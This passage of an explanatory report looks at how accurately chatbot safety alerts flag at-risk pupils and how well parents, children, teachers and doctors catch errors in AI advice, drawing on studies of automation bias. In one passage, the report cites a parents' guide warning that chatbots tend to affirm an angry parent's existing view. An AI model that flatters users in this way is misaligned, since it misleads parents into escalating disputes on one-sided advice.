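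If each alert takes 15 minutes to look into, staff spend about 52 hours on them, nearly all of it on pupils who are fine. Staff may start to skim and miss the nine real alerts, which look much like the rest. If the software flagged only 0.2% of the harmless chats, there would be about 20 false alerts, and nearly a third of all alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms would help staff far more than raising the detection rate from 90% to 100%, but the software misses one child in ten, which is a strong reason to improve detection too.

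False alerts would fall more heavily on pupils whose signals the software misreads. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chats came from autistic pupils and the software wrongly flagged 10% of those, these chats would make up a tenth of the total but more than a third of the false alerts. Worried adults would repeatedly question some of these pupils without cause, and the pupils might learn to stop writing anything personal.

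Those numbers are all assumptions, but detectors that have been tested do no better when real concerns are this rare. In *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, 98% of the messages that a health chatbot flagged as crises really were crises. But 104 of the 178 test messages were crises, a far higher share than a school would see. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* used real chats, and moderators had identified suicide risk in about one in 12 of them. In that study, 46.1% of the AI's flags matched the moderators' judgement. Because the flags exist to help the moderators, their judgements probably weren't fully independent of the AI's. The table applies each detector's rates to the 10,000 school chats.

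| Detector | Real concerns it flags | Harmless chats it flags | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 90% | 2% | 9 | 200 |
| Health chatbot | 83% | 2.7% | 8 | 270 |
| Peer support | 87.5% | 9.5% | 9 | 950 |

Neither detector was built for pupils' schoolwork, so their rates in a school would differ. The table mainly shows why a supplier's claim that "98% of our alerts are correct" means little unless the supplier also says how common real crises were in the test.

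Both the proportion of real alerts and the workload would be higher in a school where more pupils are in difficulty, such as one for children with social, emotional and mental health needs. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* followed 650 adults with clinical symptoms who used a mental health chatbot, and 26.5% of them set off at least one risk alert within 30 days.

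### How accurate school alerts are

Schools have little public evidence on the accuracy of chatbot alerts. The largest set of figures comes from Securly, which sells monitoring software. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that Securly analysed nearly 1.2 million interactions between pupils and AI in more than 1,300 US districts from December 2025 to February 2026. It flagged about 2%, or more than 24,000, as possible signs of violence, bullying or self-harm. Some were plainly serious, including a pupil's request for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts.

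Securly's figures don't show how many of the 24,000 flags were right, or how many pupils in trouble the company missed. Securly flags only 0.4% of pupils' internet searches. Pupils may confide in a chatbot more than in a search engine, but the newer system may also raise more false alarms. Securly's chief executive told Klein that it was too early to say, and that the company had had many years to refine its search alerts.

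Older school monitoring tools, which scan pupils' documents and messages, give some idea of how common false alarms might be. Fortune (2025) reported that the company Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the alerts came from homework. When the system was new, the Lawrence Journal-World reported that only nine of the first 188 alerts were classed as urgent, and that the volume of alerts was cutting into staff's personal time.

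Fortune also notes that companies keep their false-alert rates private, so a school that wants this figure has to work it out itself. False alarms are easy to count if staff record the outcome of each alert. Misses are harder to count. If only ten chats in 10,000 contain a real concern, a random sample of 600 would probably include none of them. A school could instead check whether the software had flagged the chats of pupils whom staff found to be in difficulty by other means.

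A chatbot can reduce false alarms by checking with the pupil. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how a school chatbot called Alongside does this. When its software detects a possible risk of harm, the chatbot tells the pupil it is concerned and asks whether it understood correctly. If the pupil says yes, it asks what is happening. For a severe issue, it asks about its severity, gives a crisis line, helps the pupil make a safety plan, and emails and texts staff. If the pupil says no, one of the company's clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours.

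This design is sensible because a joke or a line from a novel doesn't have to wake anyone up. But it relies on the pupil to understand the question and answer it honestly. A pupil with a language disorder might press no because the question confused her, and the clinician might not see her chat until the next evening. A pupil who agrees with whatever anyone suggests might press yes. *Triaging Casual From Critical*, a study of young people's social media messages, proposes sorting messages without asking the writer. School counsellors would see the messages that most clearly describe the writer's own risk, while exaggerations might lead only to a gentle check-in.

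Even when an alert is correct, an adult must be free to act on it. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes how Brittani Phillips, a school counsellor in Florida, received a "severe" alert about an eighth-grader from the chatbot Alongside at around 7 p.m. The alert worked because she looked at her phone then. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother and called the police, and a year later he was well. Phillips supports about 360 pupils and values the chatbot because it handles their smaller problems.

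Some alert systems may fail to send alerts when they should. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) examined the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents through a consumer product rather than a school one. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The linked parent accounts received no alerts. In separate tests that ran for weeks, four alerts arrived, one three days after the first crisis message. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

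OpenAI disputes this, telling WHYY for *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety* that the testing doesn't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It also says that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can begin. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay doesn't explain every missing alert. But a dozen or so accounts are too few to establish what triggers an alert. It therefore makes sense for a school to send test messages before relying on any alert, including some written the way its own pupils write.

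### An adult in the room

Logs and text alerts are of limited use with a five-year-old who can't type. With young children, and older ones who speak little, the supervising adult is usually beside the child. Therapists worked this way with robots before LLMs arrived. The European DREAM project studied robot-enhanced therapy for autistic children, in which a therapist supervised the robot. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) provides data from the project for other researchers.

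There is some evidence that a robot can help in therapy for autistic children. *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 73 autistic children. One group had a behavioural therapy called Pivotal Response Treatment, another had the same therapy with a small humanoid robot called NAO, and the third had standard care. A review of such studies, *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, reports that the robot group improved most in social communication.

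Those results don't transfer easily to robots that run on an LLM. Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* that in many earlier studies of robots for language learning, the robot followed a fixed script or a person controlled it remotely. An adult had in effect approved every line. Their own robot, TalBot, generates its lines during the conversation.

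TalBot combines ChatGPT with Furhat, a robot that can show facial expressions. It plays a word game with three children at a time, giving clues such as "an animal with stripes" while they take turns guessing. A Finnish team developed it with seven educators or student educators and 13 children aged five and six who had language difficulties. If a child changes the subject, ChatGPT steers the conversation back to the game. Adults stood by during the tests, ready to step in if a child kept sharing personal information.

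Sundstedt and colleagues next want TalBot to model particular grammatical forms, such as plurals, which they suspect it could do more consistently than a person can. They have not yet published results on whether children learn from it. Educators would also find the modelling harder to supervise than the sharing of personal details, because they would have to watch three children and notice whether the robot was using the right forms at the same time.

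One exchange from the tests shows what an adult in the room can add. The answer to a clue was "tiger", and a child said "tigel". The speech recognition software transcribed this as "dig" and passed it to the LLM, which used the clue to guess what the child meant and replied that the answer was almost correct. The guess was impressive, but the child had found the right word and only mispronounced it. An adult who heard "tigel" could point this out at once, while someone who later read the text sent to the LLM would see only "dig".

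## Can parents and children catch what professionals miss?

The child's mother would probably have understood "tigel" at once, because she hears him talk every day. Parents also know things about their children that aren't in the school's records. Owen, who is nine, tears up worksheets. His mother may know that he also tears up birthday cards when he has to write in them, but will happily talk about dinosaurs for an hour. She may remember that his last school tried a quiet corner and that he spent most of the spring in it. Either fact would have cast doubt on the chatbot's plan before anyone used it.

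She can miss things too, because she has never watched Owen in a maths lesson, and he may behave differently among 29 classmates than at the kitchen table. If she says noise never bothers him and his teacher says it does, both may be right. The disagreement is still useful because it gives the school a reason to find out what differs between home and school before choosing a strategy.

### When a parent sees the advice

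At a planning meeting, a parent can object before the advice affects her child, and in the United States she is a member of the team that decides on the plan. But she may be reading the draft for the first time while five professionals wait for her to agree.

Staff have usually started using a strategy by the time they send it home to Owen's mother. If the sheet tells adults to give him a quiet break whenever he gets upset over homework, she is too late to stop the school from trying it. But she will know within a week whether he finishes any homework, and the school won't know unless someone asks her.

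Some advice never reaches parents, such as the suggestions a teaching assistant gets on her phone or a chatbot's explanation of fractions. A parent may notice only that her son has begun to dread Tuesdays. A note in the home-school diary that staff are trying something new with worksheets would help her connect his dread to the change, whether or not the idea came from AI.

### What a parent needs in order to check

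Knowing that AI wrote part of a draft changes how a parent reads it. Suppose Owen's plan says that he is afraid of noise, but his mother has never seen any sign of this. If she thinks his teacher wrote it, she may assume that something happened at school and say nothing. If she knows that a chatbot drafted the paragraph, she has a reason to ask who has seen him afraid.

Seeing what the teacher typed into the AI would help her more with this than a general notice that the school uses AI, which would not help much. The Parent Educational Advocacy Training Center's *Artificial Intelligence in Special Education* (2026), a fact sheet for families in Virginia, suggests that parents ask to see the input to confirm that the information is accurate and up to date. It also suggests asking how the team makes sure that an AI-drafted goal or summary "truly reflects my child".

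The typed description is often much shorter than the plan, and a parent doesn't need to understand AI to correct it. Owen's mother could have added "when he has to write" to his teacher's account of the torn worksheets. Sharing the description need not expose much private data. James Basham, a special education professor at the University of Kansas, told Peetz Stephens that a description of a pupil's skills and difficulties is more useful to an AI tool than the pupil's name or race.

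It is unclear how often schools tell families about AI. CDT's 57% figure is the share of special education teachers who used AI for plans, and it doesn't show how many parents heard about it. Mesquite sent families no separate notice about its drafting tool. In *Using AI to Transform IEP Writing*, by contrast, a teacher describes asking parents' permission to record meetings for an AI transcript, explaining how she uses AI, and deleting each recording by the end of the day. Every parent she asked agreed. This suggests that teachers can be open about AI without much trouble, although parents may find it hard to refuse someone who will be teaching their child all year.

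Parents also need a draft they can read and enough time to read it. A school could use AI to put a 20-page plan into plain English or translate it into Polish, but someone has to check that version too. If the summary leaves out a weekly therapy session, the parent can't object to a change in that session. A few days with the draft would also let a mother check parts of it at home. She might ask her daughter to retell a story, for example, and find that she already does it easily.

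The right to object does little good if parents don't feel able to use it, and many depend on the goodwill of the people whose work they would be criticising. A teacher can make objecting easier by asking "What have we got wrong?" instead of "Are you happy with this?", since the first question implies that the draft contains mistakes.

### When the parent asks a chatbot

Many parents now use AI to prepare for these conversations. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to help fight for my special needs child*, a mother describes how lost she felt when her daughter's IEP process began. She couldn't afford a lawyer or personal advocate, so she asked ChatGPT to explain the IEP. It helped her judge whether the goals were specific and measurable, and write ones that were. It also suggested asking what support her daughter would get at lunch and recess, a question she says she would never have thought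 to ask.

That question improved the human check. The chatbot could suggest it without knowing anything about her daughter, and the school could answer it from what staff had seen. Advice that a parent acts on at home is riskier because a teacher or therapist may never see it. If Leila's father asks a chatbot for exercises for a language disorder, he may get the same pronunciation practice that was wrong for her in the school's draft, and spend his evenings on it.

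It isn't clear how many parents of disabled children use chatbots in this way. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025) cites research in which more than half of parents had used ChatGPT for parenting help, but that figure covers parents in general. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* attributes parents' use of online sources partly to short appointments, limited access to services and technical language. Chatbots are available outside appointment hours and can explain a term repeatedly.

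#### A guide for parents in disagreements

In September 2026, Arundel reported on *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy In Special Education* (2026), from the Center for Appropriate Dispute Resolution in Special Education (CADRE), which the US Department of Education funds. The guide is dated April 2026, but Arundel reports that CADRE published it in July. She also notes that the evidence on whether AI is driving complaints is more anecdotal than empirical.

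CADRE's guide recommends that parents use AI to prepare, by learning terms, organising their concerns, practising how to explain them and listing questions for a meeting. It warns against letting AI decide when to escalate a disagreement, and against sending an AI-written email without careful review. It also warns about sycophancy, which it calls affirmation bias. AI is likely to give a parent who is already angry with the school a well-written version of her own view.

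The guide advises parents not to type in names, evaluations or the IEP. This protects the child's privacy but gives the chatbot less information. Kenny Rodrequez, a school superintendent in Missouri, describes the resulting problem in *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?* (Prothero, 2025). Discussing complaints he suspects AI wrote, he says it "doesn't know the specifics". A parent who follows the privacy advice can expect general answers, which are good enough for a list of questions but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular goal suits her daughter.

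Legal advice is harder for parents to check than advice about their own child. Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process* warns that AI may misinterpret the law or cite the wrong state's laws, and that meetings can become contentious when parents rely on that advice. It recommends checking the answer and, if possible, consulting a special education lawyer. The mother in Tom's Guide could not afford one. CADRE also points parents to their state's parent training and information center.

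#### Do parents notice bad advice?

There is more research on whether parents or experts like AI advice than on whether parents notice errors in it. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on family learning, includes a study of parents' attitudes to AI support for autistic children. That study measured acceptance and intention to use the technology, which don't show how well parents spot its mistakes, because parents who accept a tool may notice errors that parents who distrust it miss.

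Jackson Brown, Stewart Muscat and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, tested a conversation agent designed for families of autistic children. Experienced evaluators judged its answers to 400 questions from parents and carers to be safe, empathetic and useful. In a separate test, the agent flagged the safeguarding issue in every question that contained one. These results are encouraging for a purpose-built tool, but because experts judged the answers, they don't show what a parent would do with a bad answer from a general chatbot.

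An older comparison gives some reason to worry that parents will miss errors in AI advice. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* describes how He and colleagues (2024) took 239 questions that autistic people or their families had posted on a Chinese medical website. Three senior physicians compared the original doctors' answers with new ones from ChatGPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. They rated the doctors' answers higher for relevance, accuracy and usefulness, but ChatGPT's higher for empathy. Newer models may well have closed the gap in accuracy. Parents can tell how kind an answer is, but they may not have the training to judge its accuracy.

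In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, a study of children with rheumatic diseases, parents and young people said they lacked confidence in ChatGPT's accuracy. But general doubt doesn't help a parent work out which of six suggestions is bad.

It helps a little if parents ask the chatbot for sources. *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* found that ChatGPT typically gave no references unless the user asked, and advises families to request them and to prefer websites ending in .gov, .edu or .org. The .org ending is a weak filter, because almost anyone can register one. Parents also have to read the cited page, since a chatbot can cite a real page that doesn't support its claim.

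Parents are better at catching errors when they have something to compare the answer with. In *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026), parents helping with ordinary homework lightly edited AI material before using it, and had to do extra "debugging" when generic answers didn't match what the school required. They could see the mismatch because they knew the school's requirements. The parent of a child with SEN can similarly check claims about her own child, but is much less able to check claims about speech therapy or the law.

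### How often learners notice a wrong answer

Researchers have measured error detection more directly in adults who learn from chatbots. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook or a search engine whenever they liked.

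Learners could report a problem using a button under every chatbot answer, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage this. Even so, learners had on average about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but their practice results suggest that many didn't notice. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of at least 30 points is probably too large for such differences to explain fully.

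Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a poor strategy for a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. People who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors correctly. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report them.

People miss many errors even when they are told there are errors to find. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students had to analyse ChatGPT's faulty solution to a problem about electrical power. Eleven found all three errors and seven found none. One student had first solved the problem alone, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and then didn't know how to proceed. Surveys of what learners notice can also overstate how well they catch errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students most often mentioned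 false citations and invented information, which they could look up, whereas detecting flawed reasoning takes subject knowledge.

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li and colleagues then tested whether learners handled errors better when a chatbot gave shorter answers or when it always expressed uncertainty. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. Constant uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. These mixed effects make sense because expressing uncertainty about every answer doesn't help learners tell which ones to doubt. Some learners may stop using the chatbot, even when it is right.

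### Children who met deliberately wrong chatbots

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (September 2026), Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues had 115 pupils aged about 7 to 18 build their own chatbots in workshops. Software rated each pupil's instructions to the chatbot. If the instructions were vague or inconsistent, it rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them wrong but still fluent. Pupils couldn't switch this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

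The study examined how pupils designed their chatbots and gives no detection rate, so it can't show whether children catch errors better or worse than Li's adults. But it does show that some children understand trust differently. Of 34 chatbots that middle school pupils built for hobbies, five were designed to give wrong answers and five to talk nonsense. One pupil called a pair of chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because both did what they were supposed to do, even though one was meant to be wrong. When an adult asks "Do you trust it?", a child may therefore answer based on whether the chatbot works as intended rather than whether its answers are correct.

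Younger pupils also tended to make their chatbots sound more confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.68 in the elementary group and 2.62 in the middle school group, against 2.29 in the high school group. The groups attended different kinds of workshop, so age may not explain the whole difference. Pupils chose these settings in a course that taught them AI makes mistakes, which suggests that the lesson alone doesn't stop children from preferring a confident answer.

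*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) examines the elementary part of this work, in which 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed talking versions of their own toys. The researchers found 58 episodes in which a toy didn't behave as the child expected. Only seven concerned facts, and the child corrected the toy in all seven. When one toy denied that the Very Hungry Caterpillar had eaten anything on Thursday, the child replied "you're lying" and then asked about the other days.

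The seven out of seven result doesn't measure how often children catch errors, because Xiao and colleagues could count a mismatch only if the conversation or the toy's settings showed what the child expected. An error that a child quietly believed would probably not appear. The class had also studied the caterpillar story, so the children had something to check the toy against. Nineteen of the 68 children in the analysis of test questions told their toy something false, such as the wrong day for the caterpillar's pears, and some did so to see whether it would object.

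In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), pupils generally trusted a chatbot about dinosaurs, astronomy and shoes, but some also tested it by asking questions they could already answer. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Ramanan and colleagues (2025) used visual puzzles to help 21 children aged 6 to 11 find AI errors, because mistakes in text are often harder to detect and need knowledge of the subject.

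#### Pupils with special educational needs

Li's results and those from the chatbot workshops cannot be assumed to hold for pupils with SEN, because Li studied adults and the workshops were for pupils in general. There are studies of pupils with SEN who use LLMs, but they may have a different focus. Hoff, Grünke and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills*, measured the writing of students with learning disabilities, not whether they could find a chatbot's mistakes.

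Hoff and colleagues note that these students often have difficulties with working memory, self-regulation and planning language. Checking an answer draws on similar abilities, since the student has to remember the claim, stop before acting on it, find another source and compare the two. Many would probably find this harder than their classmates do. There will be exceptions, such as an autistic 13-year-old who knows every locomotive on the local line and corrects a chatbot's mistake about trains before his teacher notices it.

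### What a child can show without judging the text

Children are often the best people to check claims about themselves. In Xiao's study, 36 of the 58 mismatches were about the toy's memory or identity, such as a toy getting its own name wrong, and the children nearly always tried to correct them. Wohn and colleagues describe earlier research in which some autistic participants noticed that a model had made incorrect assumptions about them. A teacher can read out single statements from a draft, such as "You like drawing" or "Loud rooms bother you", and let the child agree or disagree using words, cards or a communication device.

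Children can usually show whether teaching materials and chatbot answers helped them more easily than whether the content was true. A tool could offer a "this did not help" button with a simple picture. Suppose Leila presses it after eight of ten science explanations but only two of ten in maths. Her teacher now knows to check the science explanations, even though Leila hasn't identified an error, and may find that their sentences are very long. If the tool starts using shorter sentences and Leila then presses the button after only three of ten science explanations, the change probably helped, although a few easy topics could have the same effect.

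The button has limits, because a wrong explanation can feel helpful, as it presumably did to many of Li's learners. Some children will also press the same picture every time. Staff can test for this by swapping the pictures' positions, or by first asking about things with a known answer, such as a snack the child loves and one he always refuses.

Children who can't or won't use a button still react. The children in Xiao's study repeated requests, rephrased them, insisted or gave up, and software can log all of these. Away from the screen, an adult has to write the reaction down, along with the advice in use at the time. Most reactions have more than one possible meaning:

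| What the child does | What it might mean | What an adult can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the tablet away | The answer is too long, or the task is too hard | Read the same answer aloud and note whether he carries on |
| Asks the same question again | The answer did not help, or he enjoys repeating it | Compare with how often he usually repeats himself |
| Agrees with every suggestion | He understands, or he has learned to go along with adults | Ask him to show what he will do next |
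| Refuses to enter the room | Something there upsets him, possibly the new strategy | Note what changed that week and ask his parents |

Adults also need to record what the child was like before the advice. A week of notes is usually better than nothing, and they need only include the date, what the adult did, how the child reacted and what happened next. A pupil who cries in four lessons out of five under a new plan may be doing worse if he hardly ever cried before, or slightly better if he used to cry in all five.

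A child's mood doesn't reliably show whether advice is right. Owen was content in the quiet corner, and he may protest more in the first few days of a plan that brings him back to his writing. Staff who went only by his mood would choose the bad plan over the good one. They should still take his protests seriously, since even two sentences may be too much for him on some days. Recording both how much he writes and how upset he gets would help them tell whether the plan needs more time or the task needs to be smaller.

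## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors, and what helps them?

Reviewers can approve wrong advice, and they can also reject or change correct advice. A school therefore needs to know its reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of errors they detect and correct, and their false alarm rate, which is how often they treat correct advice as wrong. The catch rate is not enough by itself, because a deputy head who rejected every draft would catch all the errors but also reject all the correct advice.

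Suppose staff check 200 pieces of AI advice in a year and 5% of them are wrong. If staff catch 60% of the ten errors, they correct six and miss four. If they also wrongly flag 10% of the 190 correct pieces, they make 19 unnecessary changes. They would look thorough after making 25 changes, even though about three-quarters of those changes were unnecessary and four errors still reached children.

Making the AI tool more accurate can help as much as making reviewers better at catching errors. If only 2% of the advice were wrong, the same staff would miss one or two errors instead of four. But reviewers who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them. If their catch rate then fell to 25%, they would miss three errors.

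### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

The best test of teachers as reviewers is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), in which 1,339 teachers in ordinary Greek schools each checked one grade. Every teacher saw a pupil's exercise in a subject they taught, with a list marking each of its five parts as correct or incorrect. Someone had supposedly graded the exercise 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The 5 was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct part and deserved a 2.

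The researchers also told the teacher, at random, either that a colleague had proposed the 5 or that an algorithm had. The teacher then gave her own grade, and the researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the difference between her grade and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of three points.

| Proposed grade | Deserved grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
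|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. The AI label added an estimated 0.30 points to the gap (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics. That is 22% of the gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

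The 22% compares two average distances, and is not the share of errors that teachers missed. Very different grading patterns could have produced those averages. Every teacher who saw the AI label may have raised the harsh 5 to about 6.4. Or 53% of them may have left it at 5 while the rest gave the full 8, compared with 46% who left it at 5 under the colleague label. In that case the miss rates would differ by only seven percentage points.

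For lenient grades, the gap was slightly smaller under the AI label, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers corrected lenient mistakes equally well under either label. However, the average gap was larger for lenient grades than for harsh ones under both labels, so teachers did not correct lenient mistakes especially well.

#### Why would teachers defer to a harsh AI?

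Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. In separate analyses, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two explanations overlap.

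This explanation is less certain than the main result. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have rated the AI highly because they had just accepted its suggestion.

The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Still, a school shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI user will catch the most errors.

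#### What the grades can tell us about plans

The experiment excluded special schools, and checking the grade was far easier than checking an IEP. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, which someone checking a draft about Leila would not have. They still removed, on average, only about half of the harsh error, and tiredness can't explain this because they had only one item to check.

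Teachers may have left some of the remaining gap deliberately. A teacher might think one wrong answer serious enough to deduct more than two points, or might hesitate to differ from a colleague's grade by three points. Goulas and colleagues allowed for some disagreement by moving the deserved grade up or down a point, and the effect of the AI label persisted.

A draft that gives Leila a goal she met three years ago understates what she can do, just as a harsh grade does. If teachers deferred to AI on goals as they did on grades, they would be more likely to keep this one if a chatbot had written it than if a colleague had. But Goulas and colleagues think a sense of rigour made teachers defer, and that may be missing here because a goal that is too easy usually seems kind rather than strict. An experiment with IEP goals could test this by changing only the name of the supposed author.

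### Errors that people can see and errors they have to understand

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each table had a claim above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (Scope 3 is a category of emissions). The researchers had written the claims, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten claims. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

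People corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the AI had supposedly taken a real figure from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that they could see only if they understood the rules for counting emissions. False alarms had a similar cause. Only 21% of people accepted one correct claim that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction.

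At these rates, reviewers in a school would miss mostly the harder errors. Suppose the ten errors in the earlier example were five clerical slips and five errors that take training to recognise. Reviewers would catch 82% of the first kind and 31% of the second, or between five and six errors in total. Of the about four they missed, three or more would be the kind that takes training to recognise, such as a handwriting exercise for a girl who needs to type.

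Special education teachers know far more about their work than these participants knew about emissions, so they would probably catch more than 31% of the difficult errors. But the participants had the table in front of them. A teacher who wants to check Leila's reading score may have to log in to another system, and there may be no record of whether she already retells stories at home.

#### Sceptics, bonuses and extra work

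Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of it caught more errors and, despite raising more false alarms, were more accurate overall. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says of the Greek teachers that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant", which seems to conflict with this result. However, she was describing how the teachers rated AI as a group, whereas Beck and colleagues compared more sceptical people with less sceptical ones. Both findings could be true if nearly everyone accepts AI answers too readily, but sceptics do so less.

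A chance of a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three claims were all correct or all wrong, which is slight evidence that a few good drafts won't make a reviewer less careful. But ten claims take only about ten minutes, and a teacher may use the same drafting tool for years, so reviewers could still become less careful over time.

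Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they called a claim wrong. This small amount of extra work led them to call fewer claims wrong than the other half did. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Many drafting tools probably create the same incentive, because a teacher can approve a paragraph with one click but has to write a new one if she rejects it.

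### What happens when doctors get bad advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research on automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to how people divide their limited attention, giving less of it to checking a system they rely on. LLMs may make this worse because a fluent explanation makes the advice seem more credible.

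Experiments with wrong AI advice have mainly tested doctors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms and the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of them. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, whose share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

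Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an LLM system that gives sources for its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the system's advice.

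The doctors did much worse when the system was wrong. Based on the published counts, the system was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those, or about a third. They had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases and kept it in 31. In the other 44, they had started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one.

Doctors who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it when they thought a source supported the system's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which sources would seem supportive, but the size of the difference suggests that reviewers shouldn't check a draft less carefully just because it cites a source.

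#### When doctors trust AI too little

Professionals don't always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did no better with them on average, although information about the patient's circumstances did improve their work. A teacher who ignores all AI drafts could similarly miss a good suggestion for a pupil.

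*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy dropped after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, including 0.2% in which the pathologist adopted a wrong AI answer. These are shares of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so they don't show what share of the AI's errors misled pathologists. The 0.2% figure would mean that pathologists were misled by one in five of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 1% of observations, but by one in fifty if it was wrong in 10%.

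#### How much clinicians edit

AI-drafted medical notes and messages resemble education plans more than multiple-choice questions do, but researchers have often measured how much clinicians edit the drafts instead of how many errors they catch. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examines notes that software drafted from recordings of appointments. Among 960 notes, doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Some doctors changed fewer than 2% of the words on average, and one changed 69%. The unedited notes may have needed no changes, or the doctors may not have read them carefully.

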